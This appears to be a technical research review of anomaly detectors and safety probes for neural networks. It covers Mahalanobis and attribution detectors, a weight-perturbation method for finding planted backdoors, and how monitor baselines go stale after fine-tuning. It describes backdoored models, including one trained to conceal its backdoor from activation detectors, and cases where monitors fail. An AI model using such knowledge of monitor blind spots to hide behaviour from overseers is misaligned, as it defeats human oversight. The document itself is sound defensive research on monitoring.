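Plain activations did best on Llama. On Mistral, the attribution methods have slightly higher averages, but those averages include squaring, an easy task that is missing from the activation averages. Over the nine tasks that both cover, the local outlier factor averages about 0.84 with attribution patching and 0.846 with activations. In EleutherAI's earlier results, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.871, the best of any online detector at the time. Differences of a few hundredths in this table therefore mean very little.

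EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also found that none of the attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that look only at activations. This was disappointing because the effects that attribution methods estimate contain more information than activations about how a network reaches its answer.

The differences could be very large on single tasks. When Mistral classified whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution patching and 0.513 with activations. On reviews, it scored higher with activations (0.658) than with attribution patching (0.432).

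The simple combinations of activations and attribution patching that EleutherAI tried did not keep the strengths of both. On the same sentence task, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.908 with attribution patching and 0.568 with activations. When the team joined the two sets of numbers before scoring, the result fell to 0.468, worse than either alone. Averaging the two scores preserved the good result on that task but did slightly worse than activations alone across all tasks.

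Running several activation detectors side by side adds little, because they tend to succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues compared results across tasks and layers and found that the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of unseen autoencoder features. The correlation with attribution patching was only 0.60, so that method picks up something different, though nobody has found a good way to use it.

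The attribution detectors may also have measured the wrong parts of the model. In a separate test, EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts to find the connections that switched the model's behaviour. On several tasks, one important connection ran between the feed-forward parts of two late layers. The main attribution detectors altered only attention heads, so they could not have found it. The swapping test can't serve as a detector because it requires known Bob prompts.

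### Why Llama was harder

Llama's weaker quirks explain part of the gap. EleutherAI measured how much each model's answers changed when only the name changed. Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, and on Bob's prompts it leaned more towards the correct answer. Longer training probably wouldn't have fixed this, since the team had already trained each model until its performance on held-out data began to worsen.

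But the strength of a quirk didn't always predict how well detectors worked. Detection was poor on reviews even where the quirk was strong, while detectors easily found Mistral's weak quirk on modular addition.

The distance between the two groups of activations was a better guide. For each layer, EleutherAI calculated

*S* = ‖*μ*(Alice) − *μ*(Bob)‖² / Tr(*Σ*)

where *S* now stands for separation, the two *μ*s are the average activations for each group of test prompts, and Tr(*Σ*) is the total variance of all the test activations. A value of 0.01 means that the squared distance between the averages is 1 percent of the total variance. In the 2025 paper, no Mahalanobis detector did well below 0.01, and few did badly above 0.1, with the science questions as the main exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

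In EleutherAI's earlier analysis, three layers of Mistral were exceptions in the other direction, with fairly good detection despite little separation. This can happen because the Mahalanobis distance magnifies a small gap in a direction where the trusted activations hardly vary.

Fine-tuning trains a model to give Alice's answers to some names and Bob's to others, but it doesn't specify how different the activations must be in the two cases. One model might represent the cases very differently from an early layer on. Another might work out both answers for every prompt and use a small signal near the end to choose between them, a possibility that EleutherAI raises. Both models could give the same answers, but an activation detector would find Bob much more easily in the first.

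EleutherAI's measurements are consistent with this. The separation inside the models was only weakly related to the separation in their outputs, with one explaining only about 9 percent of the variation in the other. So developers can't assume that a large change in behaviour comes with a large change in activations for a detector to find.

The Mahalanobis distance can detect anomalies well in Llama. Keenan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a particular tag. These cases became easier to detect as training established the behavior more firmly. The AUROC was 0.790 after 1,024 training examples, even though the researchers counted only prompts on which the backdoor worked, and rose to 0.973 after 4,096.

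They also trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, to give the hostile reply when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The model did this correctly 97 percent of the time, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. Normalising the activations, as *Mahalanobis++* proposes, raised this to just 0.581, but it raised the AUROC from 0.660 to 0.853 on a model that the researchers had trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors.

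Detection performance also depends on the model for image classifiers. EleutherAI tried the Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The AUROC was around 0.8 for a standard classifier, but the detector did no better than chance for one trained to resist such attacks.

Johnston and colleagues wonder whether training on more text makes anomalies harder to detect, since Llama is the more capable of their two models. That would reverse an earlier finding that detection became easier in larger models. They don't claim a trend, which two models would not be enough to establish.

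EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority, though it may return to the problem if someone finds a substantially new approach. The team mainly worried that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. Johnston and colleagues still see a possible use in low-stakes settings. For example, a weak detector could help remove suspicious examples from training data when missing some of them would not be a disaster.

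### Moving a detector to another model

Mistral's baseline would be useless on Llama because the two networks learned their internal representations separately, so the same position in the activation vector means different things in each. To move the detector, engineers have to run the trusted set through the new network and calculate a new mean and covariance. Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors to each model separately, but on the population task the AUROC was still 1.000 for one model and 0.538 for the other. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another, even with a new baseline.

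Two successive checkpoints of one network are usually far more similar than Mistral and Llama, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much an ordinary update would harm a detector. Keenan and colleagues reported how well detection worked at each of several checkpoints from the same training run, but they did not carry a baseline from one checkpoint to the next.

It is also difficult to predict whether a detector will work on a new model. EleutherAI needed labelled examples of both Alice and Bob to calculate the separation between them, but a real defender has no labelled anomalies. The team tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that doesn't require labelled anomalies, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

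Developers could instead plant a known quirk in a copy of the new model and check whether the detector finds it. A failure would be a useful warning, but a success might not carry over to other tasks. On Llama, detection was perfect for addition and near chance for city populations, and a team that tested only addition would have had no reason to expect the second result.

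## Detecting anomalies by their link to trusted examples

Activation detectors did little better than chance on Llama's population questions, even though the model had learned Bob's rule. In 2026, Keenan and colleagues proposed a detector that slightly changes the network's weights many times, instead of examining activations, and scores how strongly each altered network still favours the original outputs. Scores for inputs that rely on the same mechanism should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new case if its scores don't rise and fall with those of the trusted examples.

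The classifier labels a picture "airplane" if it contains either an aircraft or an attacker's checkerboard. A small change to the weights used to recognise wings should affect the classifier's output on most ordinary airplane pictures. It should have much less effect when the label comes from the checkerboard, which depends on other weights.

### The score

Before changing anything, the engineers record the network's output for each input. After each change they measure the loss, which is high when the altered network gives the original output a low probability. They don't need to know the correct answer, because they are trying to explain what the network did.

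Here is an invented example with one trusted input, two new ones and five perturbations of the weights:

| Input | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Loss 5 | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | – |
| New, normal | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| New, anomalous | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.024 | 0.19 |

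The normal input's loss rises and falls with the trusted loss, but the anomalous input's loss mostly doesn't. The anomalous input's loss is highest at the second perturbation, where the trusted loss is only average.

The basic score for a new input *x* is its average covariance with the trusted inputs *z*:

score(*x*) = average over *z* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*; *w*)]

Here ℓ(*x*; *w*) is the loss on *x* at the perturbed weights *w*, and the covariance is taken over the perturbations. A low score is suspicious. But covariance also grows with how much the losses vary, so in the table the anomalous input gets the higher score and looks more normal. Correlation removes this effect by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations. Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary more.

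One variant, the concordance correlation coefficient, also lowers the score when two inputs' losses differ in average or spread, which makes large swings count as evidence of an anomaly. For image classifiers, the researchers can average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal airplane picture only has to resemble other airplane pictures.

Each perturbation step adds noise to the weights, but also pulls them towards low loss on a separate sample of normal inputs and back towards the real network's current values. The altered networks therefore stay close to the real one and still work. The method needs far more than five of them, because losses across so few networks can easily correlate by chance. In one test on images, results were unstable below 100 perturbations and stabilised after about 250.

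### Influence functions

The score adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example *z* and a quantity *φ*, such as the loss on some other example, the classical formula is

influence(*z*, *φ*) = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The gradients ∇*φ* and ∇ℓ(*z*) measure how *φ* and ℓ(*z*) respond to small changes in the weights. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. In a neural network, *H* usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights don't change the loss.

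*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained ones and computing −Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), *φ*(*w*)]. If *z* counted for more, training would favour weights that give *z* a lower loss. If *φ* tends to be lower at those weights, it would fall too.

Kreer and colleagues checked this by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of the data, and their estimates predicted the results about as well as the best existing approximation. On a small language model, their estimates were less accurate than that approximation, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling that model's weights. They also lack a rigorous way to choose the sampling settings.

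Influence functions normally trace a behaviour back to training data. Keenan and colleagues instead compare the new case with trusted examples that the network need never have trained on. They assume that inputs with correlated losses share a mechanism, for which there is some direct evidence. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, using separate symbols for each task. The covariance between the losses on an addition problem and a division problem was close to zero, while pairs from the same task often had much larger values. Two independent mechanisms would produce this pattern, but Adam and colleagues didn't understand the network well enough to confirm that it had them.

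### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric reason why a backdoor's losses should move separately. A direction in weight space is a particular way of changing all the weights together. A direction is sharp if a small step along it greatly raises the loss on the trusted set, and flat if the step barely changes that loss.

Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to a working classifier. A large change in a sharp direction would make the classifier worse on ordinary pictures, and routine tests would probably reveal this. A mechanism that leaves trusted behaviour intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. A useful new skill may lie there too, since Zakarin and Singh (2025) found in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* that ordinary training can still make progress when its sharpest directions are removed.

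To see what this does to the score, write *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ for how strongly two inputs' losses respond to a small step in direction *i*, and *λ*ᵢ for the sharpness of that direction. Then, approximately,

Cov ≈ Σ *g*ᵢ *g*′ᵢ / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*)  (summed over all directions *i*)

where *β* and *γ* set how strongly the sampling pulls towards low loss and towards the current weights. A direction adds to the covariance only if both inputs respond to it. Imagine a network with one sharp direction and one flat one. A trusted input with responses (2, 0) and a normal input with responses (1, 0) have a positive covariance. A backdoored input with responses (0, 3) has a covariance of zero with both.

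Real networks don't divide this neatly. The formula also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, so the researchers present it as intuition rather than a proof about real networks. They tested the idea on a network with about 12,500 weights, trained to read small images of handwritten digits before they added a backdoor. Counting from the sharpest direction down, it took 208 directions to cover 90 percent of the squared gradient for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. Even 1,605 is only about an eighth of all the directions, so "flat" is relative here.

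The theory predicts that detection succeeds when a number combining these effects exceeds 1. In the toy network the number was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold, and nobody has established that the same geometry holds in large models.

Other work differs on whether backdoored models end training at sharp or flat points. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that they end at sharper points than clean models, because they have to fit two kinds of data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, finds most backdoored models at fairly flat points when it measures the loss on clean inputs, with mixed results on poisoned ones. These findings can be reconciled with the theory, which only requires a backdoor's directions to be flat for trusted inputs. The same directions may be very sharp for inputs that contain the trigger.

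### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on ready-made backdoored classifiers from *BackdoorBench*, across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. In the main comparison, the attacker had poisoned 5 percent of the training data.

They report the defence effectiveness rating, which *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced. It rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and penalises a fall in accuracy on clean images:

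rating = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence scores 0.5 if it changes nothing, and 1 if it completely stops an attack that always succeeded before, without reducing accuracy. For detectors, the researchers counted each rejected clean image as an error.

The new method's best online version, which used the concordance coefficient, averaged 0.928. STRIP, the best of the seven rival defences, averaged 0.833. It blends an input with other images and checks how much the prediction varies. An offline version of the new method, which also compared the test images with one another, averaged 0.972.

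Some individual results were far below these averages. Against one attack on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, two of the three online versions got exactly 0.500, no better than having no defence, while a rival defence got 0.999. No version was best on every dataset. Plain average correlation did best on traffic signs, with 0.976, but worst on Tiny ImageNet, with 0.784. Someone facing an unknown attack wouldn't know in advance which version to use, although even the weakest of the three averaged 0.890.

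The advantage was much smaller when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1 percent of the training data. The best online version then averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest rival, and the offline version reached 0.70. Some of the drop may come from the rating, because even a perfect defence can't get more than 0.7 if an attack works only 40 percent of the time.

The benchmark's ratings are biased, according to *TARE* (2026), because some of the attacked networks on its public leaderboard were trained without ever reducing the learning rate and so start with lower clean accuracy. Keenan and colleagues took the results for five of the rival defences from that leaderboard. They ran STRIP, the best rival, themselves, so that comparison doesn't rely on the published ratings.

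### Results on language models

The new method's largest improvement was on the contextual trigger, which turned the Gemma 2 2B model hostile when a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.982, while four activation methods ranged from 0.454 to 0.761. The lowest of the four was an autoencoder that flags activations it can't reconstruct well, and the highest was TED, which follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

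With a simpler trigger, a fixed tag in the prompt, the researchers also compared three checkpoints from Gemma's fine-tuning:

| Training examples seen | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
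| 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

All four activation methods improved as training went on, while the new method was almost perfect from the start. The AUROC covers only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so the backdoor's early unreliability doesn't explain the difference. The backdoor worked equally often at the second and third checkpoints, yet every activation method improved between them. The activations apparently kept growing more distinctive after the behaviour had settled.

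Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. At its first checkpoint the backdoor worked on only 48 percent of triggered prompts, but the new method already had an AUROC of 0.987 on those.

Recently learned mechanisms may therefore be harder for activation detectors to find. If so, a bad mechanism in a network that keeps training would be hardest to detect just after an update introduced it. Recomputing the baseline might not help, since the weak early results didn't come from using an outdated baseline. But the evidence covers only one simple trigger in two models, so it may not apply to mechanisms that arise in ordinary training.

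The method also detected a backdoor in a model whose training had taught it to conceal the backdoor from activation detectors.

### Anomalies other than backdoors

Results on other anomalies are more mixed. An offline version perfectly separated Alice's addition problems from Bob's, but the trusted and test problems were equally difficult, and simpler detectors had already done well on addition. Llama's population questions would be a more informative test.

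On adversarial images, the AUROC ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 depending on the attack. At telling a classifier's usual images from somewhat similar unfamiliar ones, the best version reached 0.865 on one standard benchmark, while a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 0.906.

Most of the evidence comes from deliberately planted backdoors, which Keenan and colleagues use because they can't readily obtain models that reason deceptively or abnormally on their own. A planted trigger may be unusually easy to separate from everything else the network does. If a naturally occurring anomaly reused most of the network's normal mechanisms, its losses might move with the losses on trusted examples.

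### Cost, thresholds and trust

The method needs a lot of compute because it runs every input through every altered network. With 1,000 perturbations on one high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation methods took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, checking Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests would keep more than 55,000 GPUs busy all day. Using 250 perturbations might cut this by three quarters, but the researchers tested that reduction only on images.

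They suggest using a fast activation detector as a first filter, with a threshold low enough to catch most anomalies, and then confirming what it flags with the slower method. This could work for the simple trigger. For the contextual trigger, the filter would have to send nearly every prompt to the slower method, because the Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

For the image results, the researchers gave each detector the threshold that produced its best rating on the labelled test cases. This made the comparison fair but requires labels. For real use, they suggest choosing a threshold that flags a set share of trusted inputs, such as 5 percent, or adjusting it as new scores come in. They don't report how well either approach would have worked.

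The trusted set should contain only examples where the network's output is correct and comes from its normal mechanism. For example, if a picture of a real aircraft also contains the checkerboard, the label "airplane" is right, but the network may have produced it through the backdoor. If that picture is in the trusted set, later backdoored images can correlate with it.

To measure this, the researchers put triggered images into the trusted set for one CIFAR-10 classifier. When these made up 5 percent of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for average correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that keeps the best-matching class. Images with a different attack's trigger made almost no difference.

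The trusted set can be fairly small. On the same classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the sampling also requires normal inputs, and the language experiments used 4,096 of them in addition to the 313 trusted prompts.

### After an update

The score depends only on the network's behaviour around its current weights. Engineers keep the trusted inputs but no mean or covariance from an earlier checkpoint, so nothing they store goes out of date. They must repeat the sampling after each update, because the altered networks and the losses on trusted inputs come from the old weights. At Gemma's speed, recomputing the losses for 313 trusted prompts would take about an hour on one GPU, which is at least half of Cursor Tab's update cycle.

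Sampling has an advantage for a network that never stops learning. The classical influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, while Kreer and colleagues' sampling-based version applies at any checkpoint.

Reusing the old correlations to save time would be risky, because the relationship between two examples can change or even reverse. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of various animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, a dog example helped it learn the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made the sparrow harder to learn. They also found reversals in language models, for instance between opening and closing brackets. These networks were learning from scratch, so the relationships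 may change much less during a brief update to a mature model.

If an update introduces a bad mechanism that the network also uses on the trusted inputs, new sampling won't reveal it, because other inputs that trigger the mechanism will correlate with the trusted ones and pass.

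## What a weight update does to a stored baseline

A Mahalanobis detector, unlike Keenan and colleagues' method, relies on a mean and covariance stored from the reference checkpoint, so it can become outdated when the weights change.

Staleness is the loss of accuracy in a fixed monitor as the network's weights change. A common cause is representational drift, a change in how the network encodes information, even when the information survives. An update can also destroy information or add a mechanism, and these changes call for different responses.

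### Drift, loss and new mechanisms

Suppose the vault's owners retrain their network, which had separate parts for "diamond safe", "stolen in plain view" and "stolen behind a screen".

The retrained network may keep the same three states but represent them with different parts. Its predictions are then as good as before, but the owners' record links safe-looking pictures to a part that now stands for something else. The owners can fix this drift by running the trusted plans through the new checkpoint and making a new record.

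Retraining may instead merge the network's states for "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond was stolen behind a screen". Both produce the same picture, so merging them doesn't hurt a network that only has to predict pictures. Recording a new baseline wouldn't help then, because the two cases would look identical inside the network.

The network may also gain a part. This part might compute how a new alarm scares off thieves, or respond to a trigger that an attacker slipped into the training data. The old record has no entry for the part, so the detector may flag the first case where it matters. As with new sampling, a detector using a new record would treat the part as normal if it was already active on some of the trusted plans.

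One update can do all of this at once, and a jump in the number of alarms doesn't show which of these happened.

Drift has one convenient property. Refitting means computing the baseline again from the trusted set at a new checkpoint. Suppose an update turns every activation vector *h* into *Mh* + *c*, where *M* is an invertible matrix and *c* a constant vector. The refitted mean is *Mμ*₀ + *c* and the refitted covariance is *MΣ*₀*M*ᵀ. In the squared Mahalanobis distance, *M* and *c* then cancel:

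(*Mh* − *Mμ*₀)ᵀ (*MΣ*₀*M*ᵀ)⁻¹ (*Mh* − *Mμ*₀) = (*h* − *μ*₀)ᵀ *Σ*₀⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*₀)

Rotating, stretching or shifting of this kind, however large, leaves every input's score exactly unchanged if the Mahalanobis detector is refitted, but it can do a lot of harm to a detector that keeps its old baseline.

### How little drift it takes

Suppose a detector uses 100 activations. On normal inputs they are independent and normally distributed, and the engineers have scaled each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the 100 squared activations, which averages 100. The engineers set the threshold at 135.8, which 1 percent of normal inputs exceed.

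An update then raises every activation by half a standard deviation. Each squared activation now averages 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so the squared distance averages 125, and about 26 percent of normal inputs exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate rises this much because the squared distance adds up the effects of a hundred small shifts. If the detector used only one of these activations, the same shift would raise the rate from 1 percent to 2 percent.

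If the detector checks 100,000 inputs and one of them is anomalous, the original baseline produces about 1,000 false alarms and the stale one about 26,000. The detector may well still flag the anomaly with the stale baseline, but reviewers have to find it among 26 times as many false alarms.

A rotation can cause trouble even when the average doesn't move. Suppose normal activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between them. An update rotates them by 10 degrees, which mixes a little of the wide direction into the narrow one:

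new variance along the narrow axis = 100 × sin²10° + 1 × cos²10° ≈ 3.02 + 0.97 ≈ 3.99

The variance along the narrow axis quadruples, while along the wide axis it falls only from 100 to 97. The old baseline still has a standard deviation of 1 for the narrow axis, but the true value is now about 2. An alarm set at three of the baseline's standard deviations would go off for about 0.3 percent of normal inputs before the update and about 13 percent after it. The network has lost no information, since anyone who knew the angle could rotate the activations back.

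### Frozen probes after one update

Most of the evidence on how far real updates move a language model's activations comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained with labels to read one property from activations. A probe isn't an anomaly detector, because it looks for something its developers already know about. But like a stored baseline, a frozen probe applies what it learned from one checkpoint to the activations of another, so it can become outdated too.

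The most systematic study is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which used the instruction-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. One probe detected harmful prompts, another detected personal information, and a third detected high-stakes situations in artificial examples written from templates. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsamples of the data, and then froze it.

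Duan then applied twelve updates, five of which were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Three of these trained adapters for general instruction-following, safe refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those same adapters into the main weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model already quantized to four bits. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 combinations, or cells.

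| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
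| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is supposed to keep a network's outputs the same, and here it mostly kept the activations similar too. Fine-tuning doesn't have to preserve outputs. Merging an adapter instead of keeping it separate made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change to the weights, not from how engineers apply it. QLoRA was the most harmful update even though four-bit quantization did little by itself.

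The spread between probes was just as wide:

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages include the quantized models, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the personal-information probe must have had a large drop in more than 80 percent of its fine-tuned cells. It also started from the lowest AUROC, so it needed the smallest drop to end below 0.70. Duan suggests that personal details such as phone numbers may occupy low-variance directions, which fine-tuning disturbs easily. Some of the adapters were also trained directly on text containing such details. Such training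 can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on safe refusals left the refusal-compliance probe fairly stable.

AUROC can understate the practical damage. The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts it caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

The number of cells makes the evidence look larger than it is. The 2,520 cells come from 21 updated models, and because the merged models reuse the same adapters, all the fine-tuning results in the main experiment rest on eight training runs. The contrast with quantization still seems robust. It holds in both models, with or without the artificial high-stakes task, and doesn't depend on the threshold for a large drop. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, the median losses differed by at most 0.024. In a small check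 on 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost more (0.082) than probes that read the prompt (0.030), so the main results may understate the losses for monitors that watch a model as it answers.

Engineers can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained predictors on facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. For an unseen family of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best method based on simple averages. For an unseen model, the advantage was smaller (0.67 compared with 0.64) and fell short of the margin Duan had set in advance. A predictor like this can help a team decide which monitors to test first, but the team still has to test them.

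### Retraining and realignment

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether accuracy had dropped because information was lost. The new probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost accuracy. In most cases the information was still there, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly.

Retraining a probe requires labels. Realignment avoids this by fitting a map from new activations to old ones so that an old probe or baseline can still be used. Engineers run the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints and look for a matrix *A*, sometimes with an offset *b*, such that

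*A* *h*(*x*; *w*₁) + *b* ≈ *h*(*x*; *w*₀)

where *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the weights before and after the update. They then pass every new activation through the map before giving it to the old probe.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells covering three updates. In 105 of them, the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so none of them required recalibrated scores or new labels. The criterion was lenient, as a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70, but recoveries were usually much better. The personal-information probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best maps brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made performance much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's new activation to its old one.

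Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found more severe drift in small networks. After 1,500 further training steps, probe accuracy had fallen to near chance in all three runs. Applying an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, made the old probes as accurate as probes trained on the new checkpoint. Fitting the map took about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The map worked in all nine cases, but only three of these involved a network and its own later checkpoint, while the other six were pairs of networks trained separately from different random starting points.

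Dingeto also examined what kind of map was necessary and found that rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost. Recovering nearly all of it also required non-rotational changes in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. The analysis covers only three pairs, one of which is a network and its later checkpoint, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that the 10-degree rotation in the example above simplifies real drift.

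An anomaly detector needs realignment less than a probe does, because its baseline uses no labels and engineers can refit it from the trusted set. If real drift is close to affine, as both studies suggest, the cancellation shown earlier implies that refitting would undo most of the drift's effect on a Mahalanobis detector, though neither study tested this.

### When the information really goes

Dingeto also produced a case that no map could repair, by training networks to bring their activations closer to reconstructions of those activations. Newly trained probes then failed along with the old ones, so the content was no longer available at that layer. The networks still predicted text as well as before, so a team that checked only the outputs would have seen nothing wrong.

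Ordinary fine-tuning can also make content harder to read. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an added objective that kept the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read at one layer. New probes for these words reached an average AUROC of about 0.99. After fine-tuning without the added objective, new probes reached only about 0.84 at 250 steps and 0.80 at 2,000 steps, close to the 0.78 for a model never trained with that objective. Drift can't explain the drop, because Dingeto trained new probes at every stage. The information might still have been present in a more complicated form that a linear probe can't read.

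Applying the added objective on every tenth step preserved most of the readability. This approach would help only with content that someone had thought to protect, and the designers of an anomaly detector usually can't say in advance which distinction they will need.

### Why a probe may survive when a baseline doesn't

Other results suggest that frozen probes are much more robust. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was distilled, which here meant fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

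The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. This fits Duan's finding that the refusal-compliance probe, which used the same collection of prompts, was the most stable of the four. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers.

A linear probe's score is *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is now the probe's weights. If an activation moves at right angles to *w*, the score doesn't change. In a simple model where the two groups of prompts form round clouds, a 30-degree rotation would leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the separation available in the new network. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent, in each case more than the measured angle predicted. Some of the rotation was probably in directions the probes didn't use.

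A Mahalanobis detector uses every direction, so movement that leaves a probe's score unchanged can still raise the distance. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, a rotation of 30 degrees would multiply the variance along the narrow axis by about 26. Distillation also rotated directions that the probes were not reading. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts. The probes' success is therefore poor evidence that a stored mean and covariance would still have worked after the same updates.

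Even for the probes, thresholds were less stable than rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled models. Fine-tuning can also make a probe miss harmful responses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a frozen probe that stopped flagging any harmful responses during fine-tuning because their scores had fallen below its threshold, although harmful and harmless responses were still separable.

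The type of training also affects how far activations move. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos compared prompts' activations in base models and in versions trained only with reinforcement learning, and found cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. After distillation, they ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. Cursor's rapid updates also use reinforcement learning, so a single one may move the activations very little. But a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the stored baseline is still safe to use. A cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to an angle of just over 1 degree. If the variances along two axes were 100 and 1, a rotation of that size would raise the variance along the narrow axis by only 4 percent, but if they were 10,000 and 1, it would raise it to five times its original value.

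### An anomaly detector with an old baseline

One experiment used an earlier checkpoint's distribution to score anomalies in a language model, although it was meant to compare detectors, not to study staleness. EleutherAI had already trained normalising flows on activations from two layers of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. A normalising flow is a learned, reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. Here, the flow's outputs should be independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The flow should therefore map an activation that is unusual for the base model to a point where the simple distribution has low density.

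The team applied the flows to Llama after the Alice and Bob fine-tuning. When they scored inputs by their density under the simple distribution, detection was generally poor. They then fitted a new mean and covariance to the flow's outputs on the trusted Alice prompts and scored inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from that fit. The results closely matched those from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations on each task.

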